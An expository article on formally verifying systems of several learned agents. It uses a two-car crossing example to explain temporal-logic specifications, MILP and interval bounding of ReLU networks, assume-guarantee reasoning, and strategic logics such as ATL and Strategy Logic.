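# Verifying systems of several learned agents: joint correctness stated as a game

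## What does it mean to verify a system of learned agents?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system behaves as its designers require. A system of *learned agents* (agents whose perception, decisions or both come from a trained neural network) is harder than usual to verify, because several networks act at once in an environment that changes with what they do. In *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020) study a typical case in which two aircraft each carry a collision-avoidance unit built from neural networks. Every second, each unit issues an advisory, and the pilot accelerates to bring the climb rate into line with it. Whether the aircraft stay apart depends on both units, both pilots and the physics of flight. A *specification* is a precise statement of the required behaviour, and *joint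 correctness* means that the agents and the environment, running together, satisfy it.

Testing covers only the runs that somebody tried. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the usual argument for going further, which is that policies trained by trial and error against a reward can fail under rare conditions, and trial runs alone cannot rule such failures out. Even a policy that is robust at every step can end in an accident, because small errors compound over a long run. Searching cleverly for failures helps, but it is still testing. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of problems with planted failures that the standard gradient-based search has trouble finding, so a team that relied on that search would probably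 conclude that those networks had no failures.

A proof covers every behaviour of a mathematical model, but only of the model. If the model describes the brakes incorrectly, the real cars can crash even though the theorem is true.

### The agent-environment loop

Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, write the model as a loop. At each time step *t*:

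1. The environment is in a state x(t), a list of numbers such as positions and speeds.
2. Each agent *i* receives an observation oᵢ(x(t)), which may leave out part of the state.
3. The agent's policy, a trained network, turns the observations so far into an action aᵢ(t).
4. The actions of all the agents form the *joint action*, and the environment moves to a next state x(t+1) ∈ τ(x(t), a₁(t), …, aₛ(t)).

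The last line uses ∈ because the transition relation τ yields a set of possible next states. The model can therefore allow for different wind strengths or amounts of water on the road without assigning probabilities to them. A policy with memory also carries a hidden state from step to step, which is a second list of numbers that the network updates as it computes its action.

Akintunde and colleagues divide the work inside the agent differently. Their network handles only perception. It outputs a *percept*, and hand-written control logic picks the action from the percept and the agent's private state. That logic may permit several actions. For example, a pilot can respond to the same advisory with more or less acceleration.

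In both versions, the observation function is part of the model. A position sensor is easy to model. For a camera, someone has to model how the state of the world turns into pixels, and the proof is only as good as that part of the model. One benchmark in the 2026 competition, for an aircraft steering itself along a taxiway, replaces the camera with a generative network. This network produces an image from the aircraft's offset and heading, plus two numbers that represent environmental variation, and the controller network takes the image as input.

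A *path* is an infinite sequence of states (with the agents' memories, if they have any) in which each state follows from the previous one by one turn of the loop. If the policies are fixed, the environment is deterministic and there is a single starting state, there is exactly one path. Realistic problems allow a range of starting states, which usually means infinitely many paths, so nobody can check them by running them all.

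### Two cars at a crossing

A small example shows most of the difficulties. Cars A and B are at a single-lane crossing. At each step, both cars simultaneously choose Go or Wait.

| State | Choices | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Both waiting | Both Go | Collision |
| Both waiting | A goes, B waits | A across, way clear |
| Both waiting | B goes, A waits | B across, way clear |
| Both waiting | Both Wait | Both waiting |
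| One across | The other goes | Both across |
| One across | The other waits | No change |

A car that is across has no further effect, and both "collision" and "both across" are final. Three numbers describe the state: p is 1 once A is across and 0 before, q does the same for B, and c is 1 after a collision and 0 otherwise. Both cars must cross and never collide.

### Stating the requirement

A neural network may not have a correct behaviour that one can write down. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, observes that specifying which pictures show a dog is incredibly hard, and that anyone who could do it would probably not need the network. Agents are easier to specify because the requirement concerns what happens on the road, which a few numbers can describe.

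*Linear temporal logic* expresses such requirements over time. In the version that Hosseini and colleagues use, the basic statements are linear inequalities about the state, such as c ≤ 0 for "no collision". Besides "and", "or" and "not", the logic has operators that refer to later points on a path:

- ○φ ("next") holds if φ holds one step later.
- □φ ("always") holds if φ holds now and at every later step.
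- ◇φ ("eventually") holds if φ holds now or at some later step.
- ψ U φ ("until") holds if φ holds now or at some later step, and ψ holds at every step before that.

If A alone goes at the start, ○(p ≥ 1) is true there. The formula (q ≤ 0) U (p ≥ 1) requires A to cross, and B not to get across first. The full requirement for the crossing is

□(c ≤ 0) ∧ ◇(p + q ≥ 2).

The part before the ∧ is a safety requirement, meaning that something bad must never happen. Any finite stretch of a path that ends in a collision violates it. The part after the ∧ is a progress requirement, which no finite stretch can violate, because two cars that have both waited for a thousand steps might still cross on the next two. Only an infinite path on which a car waits forever violates it. In practice, people often set a *horizon*, a fixed number of steps within which both cars must be across, so that a finite run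 is enough to show failure. The "until" operator then unfolds into a finite combination of "next" operators.

A system satisfies a formula if every path from every starting state satisfies it. If we know nothing about how the cars choose, the crossing fails the requirement, because one of the paths begins with both going. Suppose instead that A's policy is always to go, and B's is to wait until A is across and then go. These policies leave only one path, in which both cars are waiting, then A is across, then both are across, and the requirement holds. Strategic logics add operators for claims about what a group of agents *could* bring about by choosing well, which quantifying over all paths does not cover.

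### Turning a network into linear constraints

Networks compute the actions on a path, so the proof has to cover the networks too. In a feed-forward network, each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and passes the result s through an activation function. A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(s) = max(0, s), which outputs 0 for negative s and s otherwise. A network of these units is *piecewise-linear*, meaning that its input space divides into finitely many regions, and on each region the output is a linear function of the input.

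Linear solvers accept linear inequalities, and z = max(0, s) is not one. It is two cases, and a variable δ that may only be 0 or 1 can select between them. Suppose s lies between −2 and 3. The constraints are

- z ≥ 0
- z ≥ s
- z ≤ 3δ
- z ≤ s + 2(1 − δ)
- −2 ≤ s ≤ 3, with δ equal to 0 or 1.

When δ = 0, the constraint z ≤ 3δ becomes z ≤ 0, so z must be 0, and z ≥ s then requires s ≤ 0. When δ = 1, the constraint z ≤ s + 2(1 − δ) becomes z ≤ s, so z must equal s, and z ≥ 0 then requires s ≥ 0. These two cases are exactly the two halves of the ReLU. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves this for any valid lower and upper bounds. The constraints for all the neurons, together with the weighted sums between layers, describe the whole network exactly.

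Validity matters here because if s could reach 4, the constraints above would silently exclude that case, and a solver might certify a false property.

A *mixed-integer linear program* (MILP) is a set of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. To check whether a network can violate a property, one adds inequalities for the allowed inputs and for the outputs that violate it, then has a solver search for values that satisfy them all. Any solution includes an input that causes a violation, and if there is no solution, the property holds for every allowed input. The environment's dynamics can be encoded in the same way if they are also piecewise-linear. Hosseini and colleagues call that restriction insignificant, partly because piecewise-linear functions can approximate other dynamics to any desired precision. This seems a little hasty, because a proof about the approximation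 carries over to the original dynamics only if the model also allows for the approximation error, for instance as an extra margin in the set of next states.

The numbers −2 and 3 also affect how fast the solver runs. Solvers usually start from an easier, relaxed problem in which δ may be any number between 0 and 1. At s = 0 the true output is 0, but the relaxed constraints allow z up to 1.2. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) compares this encoding with one that uses the larger of the two magnitudes, here 3, on both sides. That encoding is also exact when δ is 0 or 1, but its relaxation allows z up to 1.5. The looser the relaxation, the more cases the solver may have to try.

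Tight bounds can also show that a neuron's input stays on one side of zero. The neuron is then linear and needs no binary variable, as *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) notes. Each neuron whose input could still have either sign can double the number of cases. According to *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025), even powerful commercial solvers generally cannot solve the exact encoding of a network with hundreds of such neurons.

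### Bounding a network by intervals

Interval arithmetic gives valid bounds with the least computation. It starts with the range of every input, works out the smallest and largest value each neuron could have, and carries those ranges to the next layer.

Give car B a sensor and a very small network. The input x is A's position in metres along its road, with 0 at the middle of the crossing. The network has two neurons and adds their outputs:

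z₁ = ReLU(x), z₂ = ReLU(−x), y = z₁ + z₂.

y is A's distance from the middle, and B chooses Go only if y is greater than 4. If A is between −2 and 3, the true value of y is at most 3, so B always waits.

Interval arithmetic puts z₁ between 0 and 3 and z₂ between 0 and 2, and therefore y between 0 and 5. This bound is safe because y can never fall outside it. An upper bound of 4 or less would have proved that B waits, but an upper bound of 5 is inconclusive, even though the property is true. The bound is too loose because interval arithmetic treats z₁ and z₂ as independent. For y to reach 5, A would have to be at 3 and −2 simultaneously.

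Splitting the input range fixes this. For x between −2 and 0, z₁ is 0 and y is at most 2. For x between 0 and 3, z₂ is 0 and y is at most 3. Both bounds are below 4, which completes the proof. The relaxed linear constraints prove it without a split, because they keep the link between the neurons and x. They give z₁ ≤ 3(x + 2)/5 and z₂ ≤ 2(3 − x)/5, so y ≤ (x + 12)/5, which is at most 3 on this range.

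Larger networks need many splits, and Marzari and colleagues point out that the number can be exponential in the worst case. The bounds can also loosen further as they pass from one time step to the next. Even so, the combination works well. The best tools in the 2026 competition propagate linear bounds on graphics processors and split wherever the bounds are too loose.

### Sound, complete, and what the tools deliver

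A verification method is *sound* if everything it proves is true. It is *complete* if it can prove every true statement in its class. Interval arithmetic without splitting is sound but incomplete, as car B's network shows. The exact MILP encoding is sound and complete, given valid bounds and enough time.

A *counterexample* is a concrete behaviour that violates the specification. It is an input for a single network and a path for a system of agents, such as the path on which both cars go at once. Anyone can check a counterexample by running it. A failed interval proof does not produce a counterexample, so tools can return "unknown" as well as "holds" or "violated".

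These definitions describe algorithms, but the programs that implement them can have bugs and rounding errors. The competition's organisers take both seriously, so a correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. On the main track, the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems and had one answer marked incorrect. NeuralSAT, in fourth place, settled 2,637 and had 94 marked incorrect, including answers that lacked the required counterexample. Calling a tool "sound" is therefore a claim about its design, and the program's own record is worth checking too.

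Rounding causes a subtler problem. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample that missed the constraints by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another correctly refuted the slightly relaxed version. Since 2026 the input must meet the specification exactly. If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the organisers do not use the result to penalise a rival that claimed a proof. There is no comparable check yet for the verdict "holds", so anyone who relies on it is trusting the program that produced it. Ladner and colleagues name a longer-term goal of requiring tools to submit proofs with that verdict.

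### Why even one network is hard

The simplest question about a ReLU network is whether some input in a given range and the resulting output satisfy a given list of linear inequalities. This problem is NP-complete. A proposed input is quick to check, but no known algorithm finds a suitable one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists.

Bollig's notes contain a short proof, which turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, 3SAT, consists of k clauses such as "X₁ or X₂ or X₃", and the task is to make all of them true together. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. Then

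1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. (For "not X₁", put 1 − x₁ in place of x₁.) Add these terms over all the clauses, and the output is k exactly when every clause holds. One loophole remains, since the inputs could take values such as 0.5. The expression

ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) − 0.5

closes it, because it is 0 only when x is 0 or 1, and the specification can demand a 0 for every input. It is car B's distance network again, moved by half a unit. A fast method for questions about networks would therefore also be a fast method for 3SAT.

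Finding a violation is thus NP-complete, and proving that none exists is coNP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in earlier proofs and showed that the problem is NP-hard even with one hidden layer and a single output. The difficulty comes from determining which ReLUs are active, because once that is fixed, an ordinary linear program can find the rest. Approximation is also hard in the worst case. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, proved that it is NP-hard to approximate a ReLU network's largest output within any multiplicative factor.

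Typical cases are easier than the worst case, and tools have improved a great deal. *Reluplex* (2017) presented an early solver for linear arithmetic with ReLUs and tested it on the 45 networks of ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons, and the checks took between seconds and days, with some never finishing. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per property. Hard instances are still common, though. On six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify, α,β-CROWN ran past 1,000 seconds on 2,994 of 60,000 queries. Each of those queries concerns one pass through one network. Verifying two cars over ten steps, each with a 300-neuron network, would put 6,000 ReLUs into a single program.

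## Why is it not enough to check each agent on its own?

Each of the two cars at the crossing can run one of two policies, which gives four possible systems. Policy W waits while the other car is at the line and otherwise goes. Policy G goes immediately.

| Car A | Car B | What happens | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | W | A crosses, then B | Met |
| W | G | B crosses, then A | Met |
| W | W | Both wait forever | Progress fails |
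| G | G | Collision | Safety fails |

W enters only when the other car is out of the way, so it never collides with any partner, but it gets across only if the partner clears. G always enters, so it is safe only if the partner waits.

So neither policy is correct or incorrect by itself. Suppose there were one test for car A's policy and another for car B's, and the system were correct exactly when both policies passed. G would pass A's test because (G, W) is correct, and it would pass B's test because (W, G) is correct. Then (G, G) would also count as correct, but the cars collide when both use G.

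We can still check a car on its own if we assume something about its partner. A lenient check accepts an action if at least one choice by the partner makes it safe. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) gives an example in which two agents each control one number, 0 or 1, and see only their own. The only unsafe state is (1, 1). Setting one number to 1 is safe if the other is 0, so a lenient check lets both agents move to 1.

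A strict check accepts an action only if it is safe whatever the partner does. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an example with the same structure as the crossing, in which a strict check leaves each agent with only the action 0. At the crossing, it leaves each car with only Wait, so neither crosses. No policy could pass a strict check of the full requirement, because the partner might never move.

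### When separate checks are exact

Marzari and colleagues nevertheless define verification for cooperative teams agent by agent. In their Definition 6, the team violates its specification exactly when

fᵢ(hᵢ, oᵢ) ∈ Y for some agent *i* and some feasible hidden state hᵢ.

Here fᵢ is the agent's network, oᵢ is its current observation, and Y is the set of unsafe outputs. A hidden state is feasible if some real history of interaction could produce it. Marzari and colleagues add that one can then check the agents independently and in parallel "without added conservatism", because the worst agent determines whether the team is safe.

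Checking each agent on its own is exact when the requirement is a conjunction of conditions on single agents. For example, a team of cars breaks the requirement "No car accelerates at more than 3 m/s²" if and only if one of the cars does. More generally, the acceptable joint actions have to form what Adalat and colleagues call a *rectangle*. Each agent has its own list of actions, and every combination drawn from the lists is acceptable.

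Avoiding a collision is a different kind of condition. When both cars are at the line, three of the four joint actions are acceptable, and those three do not form a rectangle. There are only four possible sets Y, so one can try them all:

- If Y is empty, the definition accepts (Go, Go).
- If Y contains only Go, it rejects (Go, Wait), which is safe.
- If Y contains only Wait, it accepts nothing except the collision.
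- If Y contains both actions, it rejects everything.

Giving each car its own set of forbidden actions helps a little. Suppose A's set is empty and B's set contains Go while A is at the line. The check then accepts (G, W) and rejects (G, G). It also rejects (W, G), which is correct because whoever wrote the sets decided that A goes first. But it still accepts (W, W), because neither car's Wait is wrong on its own.

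Hidden states can also make separate checks report violations that cannot occur. Suppose a rule forbids sounding the horn, and B's network sounds it after ten steps of waiting. If A runs G, B never waits that long, and the team obeys the rule. Someone who checks B without knowing A's policy has to allow for the long wait, and will report a violation. Separate checks avoid these false alarms only if an analysis of the whole system establishes which hidden states are feasible, and that analysis is much of the work that separate checks were supposed to save. Marzari and colleagues list it as an open question when verifying each agent separately is enough to guarantee the team's safety.

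### Two cars with the same network

Suppose that both cars run the same deterministic policy, and each observes only whether it and the other car are at the line. They start with identical observations and memories, so they choose the same action. If both choose Go, they collide. If both choose Wait, neither moves, so their observations and updated memories are identical again, and they again choose the same action. By induction, they either collide eventually or wait forever. A rule such as "wait ten steps, then go" only postpones the crash, and more training cannot help, because the argument holds for any weights.

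In *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026) trace the general result to Angluin's 1980 proof about anonymous processors in a network. The result matters here because, as they note, giving every agent the same weights is standard practice for cooperative teams of interchangeable agents.

There are good reasons for agents to share a network. *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* (2025) explains that sharing multiplies the size of each training batch by the number of matching agents, which makes training faster and more stable. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) compared shared and separate networks on ten StarCraft battle maps. Sharing gave the higher median win rate on all ten, but the gap varied widely, from 90.6% against 13.0% on one map to 100% against 99.1% on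 another. Units in a battle usually stand in different places and see different things, so the symmetry argument rarely applies to them fully.

In the *XOR game*, two players each pick one of two actions and score only if they pick differently. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that a shared policy cannot learn to play this game optimally, but separate policies can.

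Letting the shared policy choose actions at random helps only partly. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) analyses a version of the game for an even number *n* of players, where the first half must all choose one action and the second half the other. The best shared policy tosses a fair coin for each player and succeeds with probability 2/2ⁿ, which is 50% for two players and about 0.2% for ten.

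The crossing is an easier case, because cars that have both waited can try again. Suppose each car at the line independently goes with probability θ at every step. Exactly one car goes with probability 2θ(1 − θ), and both go with probability θ². So the first step on which either car moves is safe with probability 2(1 − θ)/(2 − θ), or about 95% if θ is 0.1. A smaller θ brings this probability closer to 1 but makes the waits longer. The probability never reaches 1, so a requirement that every path be safe still fails.

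To do better, the agents have to differ in some way. Patil and colleagues propose a design in which each agent draws a random number at every step and broadcasts it, and its network ignores the agents with lower numbers. This network succeeded every time in the XOR game, while the baselines that lacked such a ranking succeeded about half the time. But when they trained it with two players and three actions and then added a third player, it failed. The random numbers make a solution possible, but someone still has to check that the network found it.

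A more common remedy is to add an identifier to each agent's observation. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that a single network can then learn to act differently for each agent. The same weights could run G in the car with identifier 1 and W in the car with identifier 2. *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that when its agents had no identifiers, coordination failed and the learning errors kept fluctuating. A verifier must then check the network once for each identifier, and also check that no two cars can have the same one.

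Sometimes the agents' ordinary observations are enough to tell them apart. *Communication-Efficient Actor-Critic Methods for Homogeneous Markov Games* (2022) gives conditions under which agents can then share a policy without losing performance, using the example of a team that spreads out to cover a set of landmarks. The rule "give way to the car on your right" is the same for every driver, and it works for two cars on crossing roads because only one of them has the other on its right. With four cars, one arriving from each direction, they all wait because each has another car on its right.

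### Assume-guarantee reasoning

There is a way to keep most of the work local without pretending that the agents are independent. *Assume-guarantee reasoning* proves each agent correct under an assumption about the others, and then proves that the others satisfy it. Brorholt and colleagues write ⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩ for "assuming A, component C will guarantee G". For the system (G, W), the proof has three steps:

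1. With no assumption, B's policy guarantees that B does not go before A is across.
2. Assuming that, A's policy guarantees that A gets across without a collision.
3. Assuming that A gets across without a collision, B's policy guarantees that B does too.

Together these imply □(c ≤ 0) ∧ ◇(p + q ≥ 2). Each step involves only one car's network and represents the other car by a one-line assumption. For (G, G) the proof fails because B's policy does not satisfy the assumption that A's proof makes about it.

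Brorholt and colleagues measured the saving on a line of cars with adaptive cruise control, in which each car must stay less than 200 metres behind the one in front without touching it. They computed *shields*, which are filters that allow a learned policy to take only safe actions. A car cannot prevent the car behind from hitting it, and a crash would bring it to a standstill, so it could no longer stay within 200 metres of the car in front. They therefore computed each car's shield on the assumption that the car behind will not hit it, which the shield of the car behind guarantees.

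With three cars and the distance limit cut from 200 metres to 50, one shield for the whole line took 78 minutes to compute, against 3 seconds for separate shields. At the full 200 metres, the computation of the single shield was stopped after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. A separate shield took 6.5 seconds and could be reused for all nine controlled cars in a line of ten. However, separate shields may forbid some behaviour that would be safe if the cars coordinated.

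Finding the assumptions is the hard part. *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves, for pairs of communicating programs, that a suitable assumption exists whenever the pair is correct. The proof uses the other program itself as the assumption, which is valid but saves no work. To be useful, an assumption must be much simpler than the component it stands for. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018), an early proposal to use the method on systems with neural networks, identifies finding suitable assumptions and guarantees as the main challenge. Brorholt and colleagues describe finding them as an art and take their own as given.

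### Where circular assumptions fail

In the three-step proof, each step relies only on earlier ones. With (W, W), each car's policy guarantees that the car gets across, assuming that the other does. Both guarantees are true, and each provides the assumption that the other needs, yet both cars wait forever.

*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) illustrates the problem using two small programs. One repeatedly copies *d* into *c*, the other repeatedly copies *c* into *d*, and both numbers start at 0. Each program keeps its own number at 0 forever if the other does, and both numbers stay at 0. Each program also eventually sets its own number to 1 if the other does, but neither number ever becomes 1.

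"Always 0" is a safety property. For it to fail, one program would have to break it first, while the other still satisfied it, and the two separate proofs show that this can't happen. "Eventually 1" is a progress property, so it has no first failure for the proofs to rule out.

Carelessly stated safety proofs can go wrong too. If each car's proof assumes that there is never a collision and then concludes the same thing, both proofs are valid but don't show that the cars are safe, and (G, G) passes. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) describe this kind of mutual dependence as a known source of unsoundness. The usual remedy is induction over time, which assumes no collision up to step *t* − 1 and proves that there is none at step *t*. For (G, G), this proof correctly fails at the first step.

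*Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness* (McMillan, 1999) extended the remedy to progress. Its example is a processor in which one instruction may need another's result. Proving that every instruction finishes requires assuming that the instructions it depends on finish. An instruction that produces a result always enters the processor at least one step before the instruction that uses it, so the assumption only concerns earlier arrivals, and every chain of dependence ends. The same proof would work at a crossing where cars arrive one at a time and each waits only for those that came before it, but it does not work for two W cars that arrive together.

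Adalat and colleagues apply circular reasoning to agents that are still learning. A *contract* gives every agent a safety guarantee to keep, and the guarantees together must imply the team's specification. Their algorithm certifies the whole contract at once:

1. Combine the model of the environment with a small monitor for each guarantee, which records whether the agent has broken it.
2. Delete every state in which some guarantee is already broken.
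3. Delete every state that has no rectangle of joint actions whose outcomes all avoid the deleted states. Repeat until nothing more disappears.
4. If the starting state survives, the contract is certified, and each agent may choose freely from its own side of the rectangle.

Any combination of the permitted choices then provably satisfies the specification, provided each agent can work out its own list from what it observes. The agents need not communicate while they act. But the logic has no "eventually" operator, so a contract under which both cars wait forever would pass. Whether the cars get across depends on the reward, which the learning algorithm uses to choose among the certified contracts.

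While both cars are at the line, the largest collision-free rectangles are "A may take any action, B waits" and "B may take any action, A waits". Either one prevents a collision, but both cars have to follow the same one, so someone has to choose for the two cars as a group, or *coalition*.

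## Why state joint correctness as a game?

Anyone who wants to verify a system of agents must first decide whose choices are still open. For the crossing, three answers are plausible, and each gives "the system is correct" a different meaning.

If both cars run fixed trained policies, only the environment's behavior is not fixed, and the system is correct if every path satisfies the specification.

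Or we may control only car A, while car B could do anything, including what a malicious driver would do. Then we ask what A can guarantee no matter what B does.

In another case, we know B's aim, which is to get across undamaged, but not its policy. We then ask what happens when each car pursues its own goal, because treating B as an attacker would be too pessimistic and relying on its help would be too optimistic. The usual approach is to study equilibria, in which no car gains by changing its strategy alone.

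A game can express all of these. It has players, actions, and rules that determine the next state. Our assumptions about how the players choose vary from case to case, and fixing a car's policy removes a player.

### Games with simultaneous moves

Temporal logics could already ask whether all paths satisfy a property, or whether some path does. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, added a question that lies between the two. Can one part of a system choose its actions so that the property holds however the rest chooses? They ask it about a *concurrent game structure*, which consists of

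- a number of players
- a finite set of states
- for each state, the basic statements that are true there
- for each player in each state, at least one available action
- a transition function, which gives the next state for every joint action.

The environment can be one of the players. In the agent-environment loop, a joint action could lead to several next states. In the game, it leads to exactly one, so the strength of the wind becomes an action that the environment chooses.

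The crossing has two players and five states. If a car that is across or has crashed can only do nothing, there are ten transitions, four of them from the starting state. The number of joint actions grows quickly with the number of players. Ten cars at the line, with two actions each, have 1,024 joint actions.

A strategy gives an action for every *history*, the sequence of states so far. A trained policy is one of many possible strategies.

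### What a coalition can guarantee

*Alternating-time temporal logic* (ATL) puts a coalition C in front of a temporal formula φ. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ holds in a state if the members of C have strategies such that φ holds on every path from that state where they follow those strategies.

The formula quantifies over the coalition's strategies first, so they have to work against everything the other players could do, including behaviour designed to defeat them. It means that all paths satisfy φ if C is empty, and that some path does if C contains every player. ATL therefore includes both of the older questions as extreme cases.

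In our model a collision is final, so a car that gets across has not collided, and p ≥ 1 is enough to express that A crossed safely. At the start, with deterministic strategies:

| Formula | Meaning | True? |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨A⟩⟩□(c ≤ 0) | A can avoid a collision forever | Yes |
| ⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩◇(p + q ≥ 2) | Together they can both cross safely | Yes |
| ⟨⟨A⟩⟩◇(p ≥ 1) | A can guarantee that it crosses safely | No |
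| ⟨⟨B⟩⟩□(p ≤ 0) | B can guarantee that A never does | No |

The last two rows are consistent, although they look contradictory. No deterministic strategy gives A a guarantee. If A would go at some step while both cars are still at the line, B can wait until that step and then go too. If A would never go first, B can wait forever. B has no guarantee either. If B's strategy ever has it go, A can wait until B is across and then follow, and if B always waits, A can go.

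This depends on the moves being simultaneous. If A had to commit first at each step and B could watch before choosing, B could block A forever by going when A goes and waiting when A waits. If B had to commit first, A could always get across. A model that lets one car see the other's action slightly too early can therefore give the wrong verdict. Every strategy of B has a reply that gets A across, but A can't pick that reply without knowing what B is about to do. Randomised strategies change the result, because B can't predict A's random choices.

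Coalition formulas can also sit inside one another. Belardinelli and Malvone (2020), in *Verifying Strategic Abilities in Multi-Agent Systems via First-Order Entailment*, use the example of a train that asks a controller for permission to pass a gate. The train alone cannot guarantee that it gets in, because the controller may refuse. But

⟨⟨∅⟩⟩□(out → ⟨⟨train, controller⟩⟩◇in)

is true. Whatever has happened so far, whenever the train is outside, the two of them can still get it in together.

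### Checking a coalition formula

For ⟨⟨C⟩⟩◇φ, the algorithm works backwards from the goal:

1. Start with the set of states in which φ holds.
2. Add every state in which C has a joint action that leads into the set whatever the other players do.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new. The formula is true in exactly the states of the final set.

To check whether A can guarantee to get across, the algorithm starts with the states "A across" and "both across". It adds "B across", because A can then go. It doesn't add "both waiting", because if A goes, B might go too, and if A waits, B might also wait. There are no other states to add, so the formula is false at the start. For □, the algorithm starts with all the acceptable states and deletes those from which C cannot keep the system inside the set, much like the contract algorithm of Adalat and colleagues.

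The running time grows linearly with the number of transitions and with the length of the formula. It can still be long because, as Alur and colleagues point out, the number of states is typically exponential in the size of the description that an engineer writes. For example, thirty yes-or-no variables give about a billion states.

A "yes" means that a suitable strategy exists, but the trained network may follow a different one. If the answer is "no", training cannot produce a deterministic policy that succeeds, because no such strategy exists. To check one particular policy for A against every possible B, we fix the policy and treat B's actions as part of an uncertain environment, so the question is again about all paths. We need the coalition operator when the coalition still has choices to make, as the pilots do in the aircraft model of Akintunde and colleagues.

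Coalition guarantees also carry over to larger systems. If a component can reach a goal whatever its surroundings do, it can still do so when other components join it. A component that reaches the goal on *some* path may lose that path. For safety, Alur and colleagues give a weaker necessary condition, which is that no component can violate the requirement on its own. This condition is not sufficient, because both cars at the crossing meet it and (G, G) still fails.

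### ATL∗ and Strategy Logic

ATL allows only one temporal operator directly after each coalition. Consider

⟨⟨A⟩⟩□(c ≤ 0) ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩◇(p + q + c ≥ 1).

The first part says that A can avoid a collision, which it does by waiting. The second says that A can end the standoff, which it does by going, since the result is either a crossing or a crash. Both parts are true, but they need different strategies. The logic ATL∗ allows any formula of linear temporal logic after the coalition, so we can ask for a single strategy that does both:

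⟨⟨A⟩⟩(□(c ≤ 0) ∧ ◇(p + q + c ≥ 1)).

This is false. With extra nesting, ATL could also express this particular requirement, but it has no general way to express ⟨⟨C⟩⟩□◇φ, which means that C can make φ happen again and again.

The extra freedom makes ATL∗ harder to check. The problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, which means that the worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the length n of the formula, like 2 to the power 2ⁿ. For a fixed formula, the time grows only polynomially with the size of the model.

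Neither logic can name a strategy and use it again. Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2011), in *Reasoning About Strategies*, introduced a version of *Strategy Logic* that can. It treats strategies as variables, which a formula first quantifies and then assigns to agents. Write (A, x) for "A follows strategy x". Then "A can guarantee to get across" becomes

∃x ∀y (A, x)(B, y) ◇(p ≥ 1).

Two agents can also share a strategy. The formula

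∃x (A, x)(B, x) ◇(p + q ≥ 2)

asks whether both cars can get across by following the same one. At the crossing it is false, although it becomes true if B may use a different strategy y. This is the symmetry argument about two cars with the same network, now written as a formula that an algorithm can check.

Strategy Logic's quantifiers can also alternate more often than ATL's. In ∃x ∀z ∃y, the strategy x must work for every z, while y may depend on z. This order would suit a policy that engineers fix before deployment, a rival that adapts to it, and a partner that the engineers can retrain afterwards. Strategy Logic can also let one agent switch strategies during a run while the others keep theirs. It can also compare what an agent gets from its strategy with what it would get by deviating, which is how an equilibrium is defined.

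Mogavero and colleagues proved that the checking problem is decidable, in time polynomial in the size of the model but *non-elementary* in the size of the formula. Roughly, each alternation between ∃ and ∀ can add another exponential, so no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the time for all formulas. They also found a fragment, one-goal Strategy Logic, that includes ATL∗ and is no harder to check than ATL∗ in the worst case. In this fragment, each temporal goal has its own quantifiers and its own assignment of strategies to all the agents. Choosing a good action then requires knowing only what the other strategies do on the history so far. In the full logic, a strategy may have to depend on what another strategy would have done in situations that never arise.

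### What the agents can see and remember

So far, both cars have seen the whole state. Now put the crossing in thick fog, so that each car knows only whether it is itself at the line, across or in a collision. Whether the two cars can both get across then depends on memory:

| | Sees the whole state | Sees only itself |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | Yes | No |
| Remembers everything it has seen | Yes | Yes |

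Without memory, a car in the fog has to do the same thing at every step it spends at the line. If both go, they collide. If A goes and B waits, B waits forever, because it never finds out that A has left. With memory, they can agree that A goes at the first step and B at the second, since B can count steps instead of having to see A leave.

When the agents see everything, memory makes no difference to ATL, because the backwards algorithm finds one good action for each state. Memory can still matter for ATL∗. Suppose the cars must stay at the line for exactly one step and then cross. They need memory to do this, because without it they either leave the starting state at once or never leave it.

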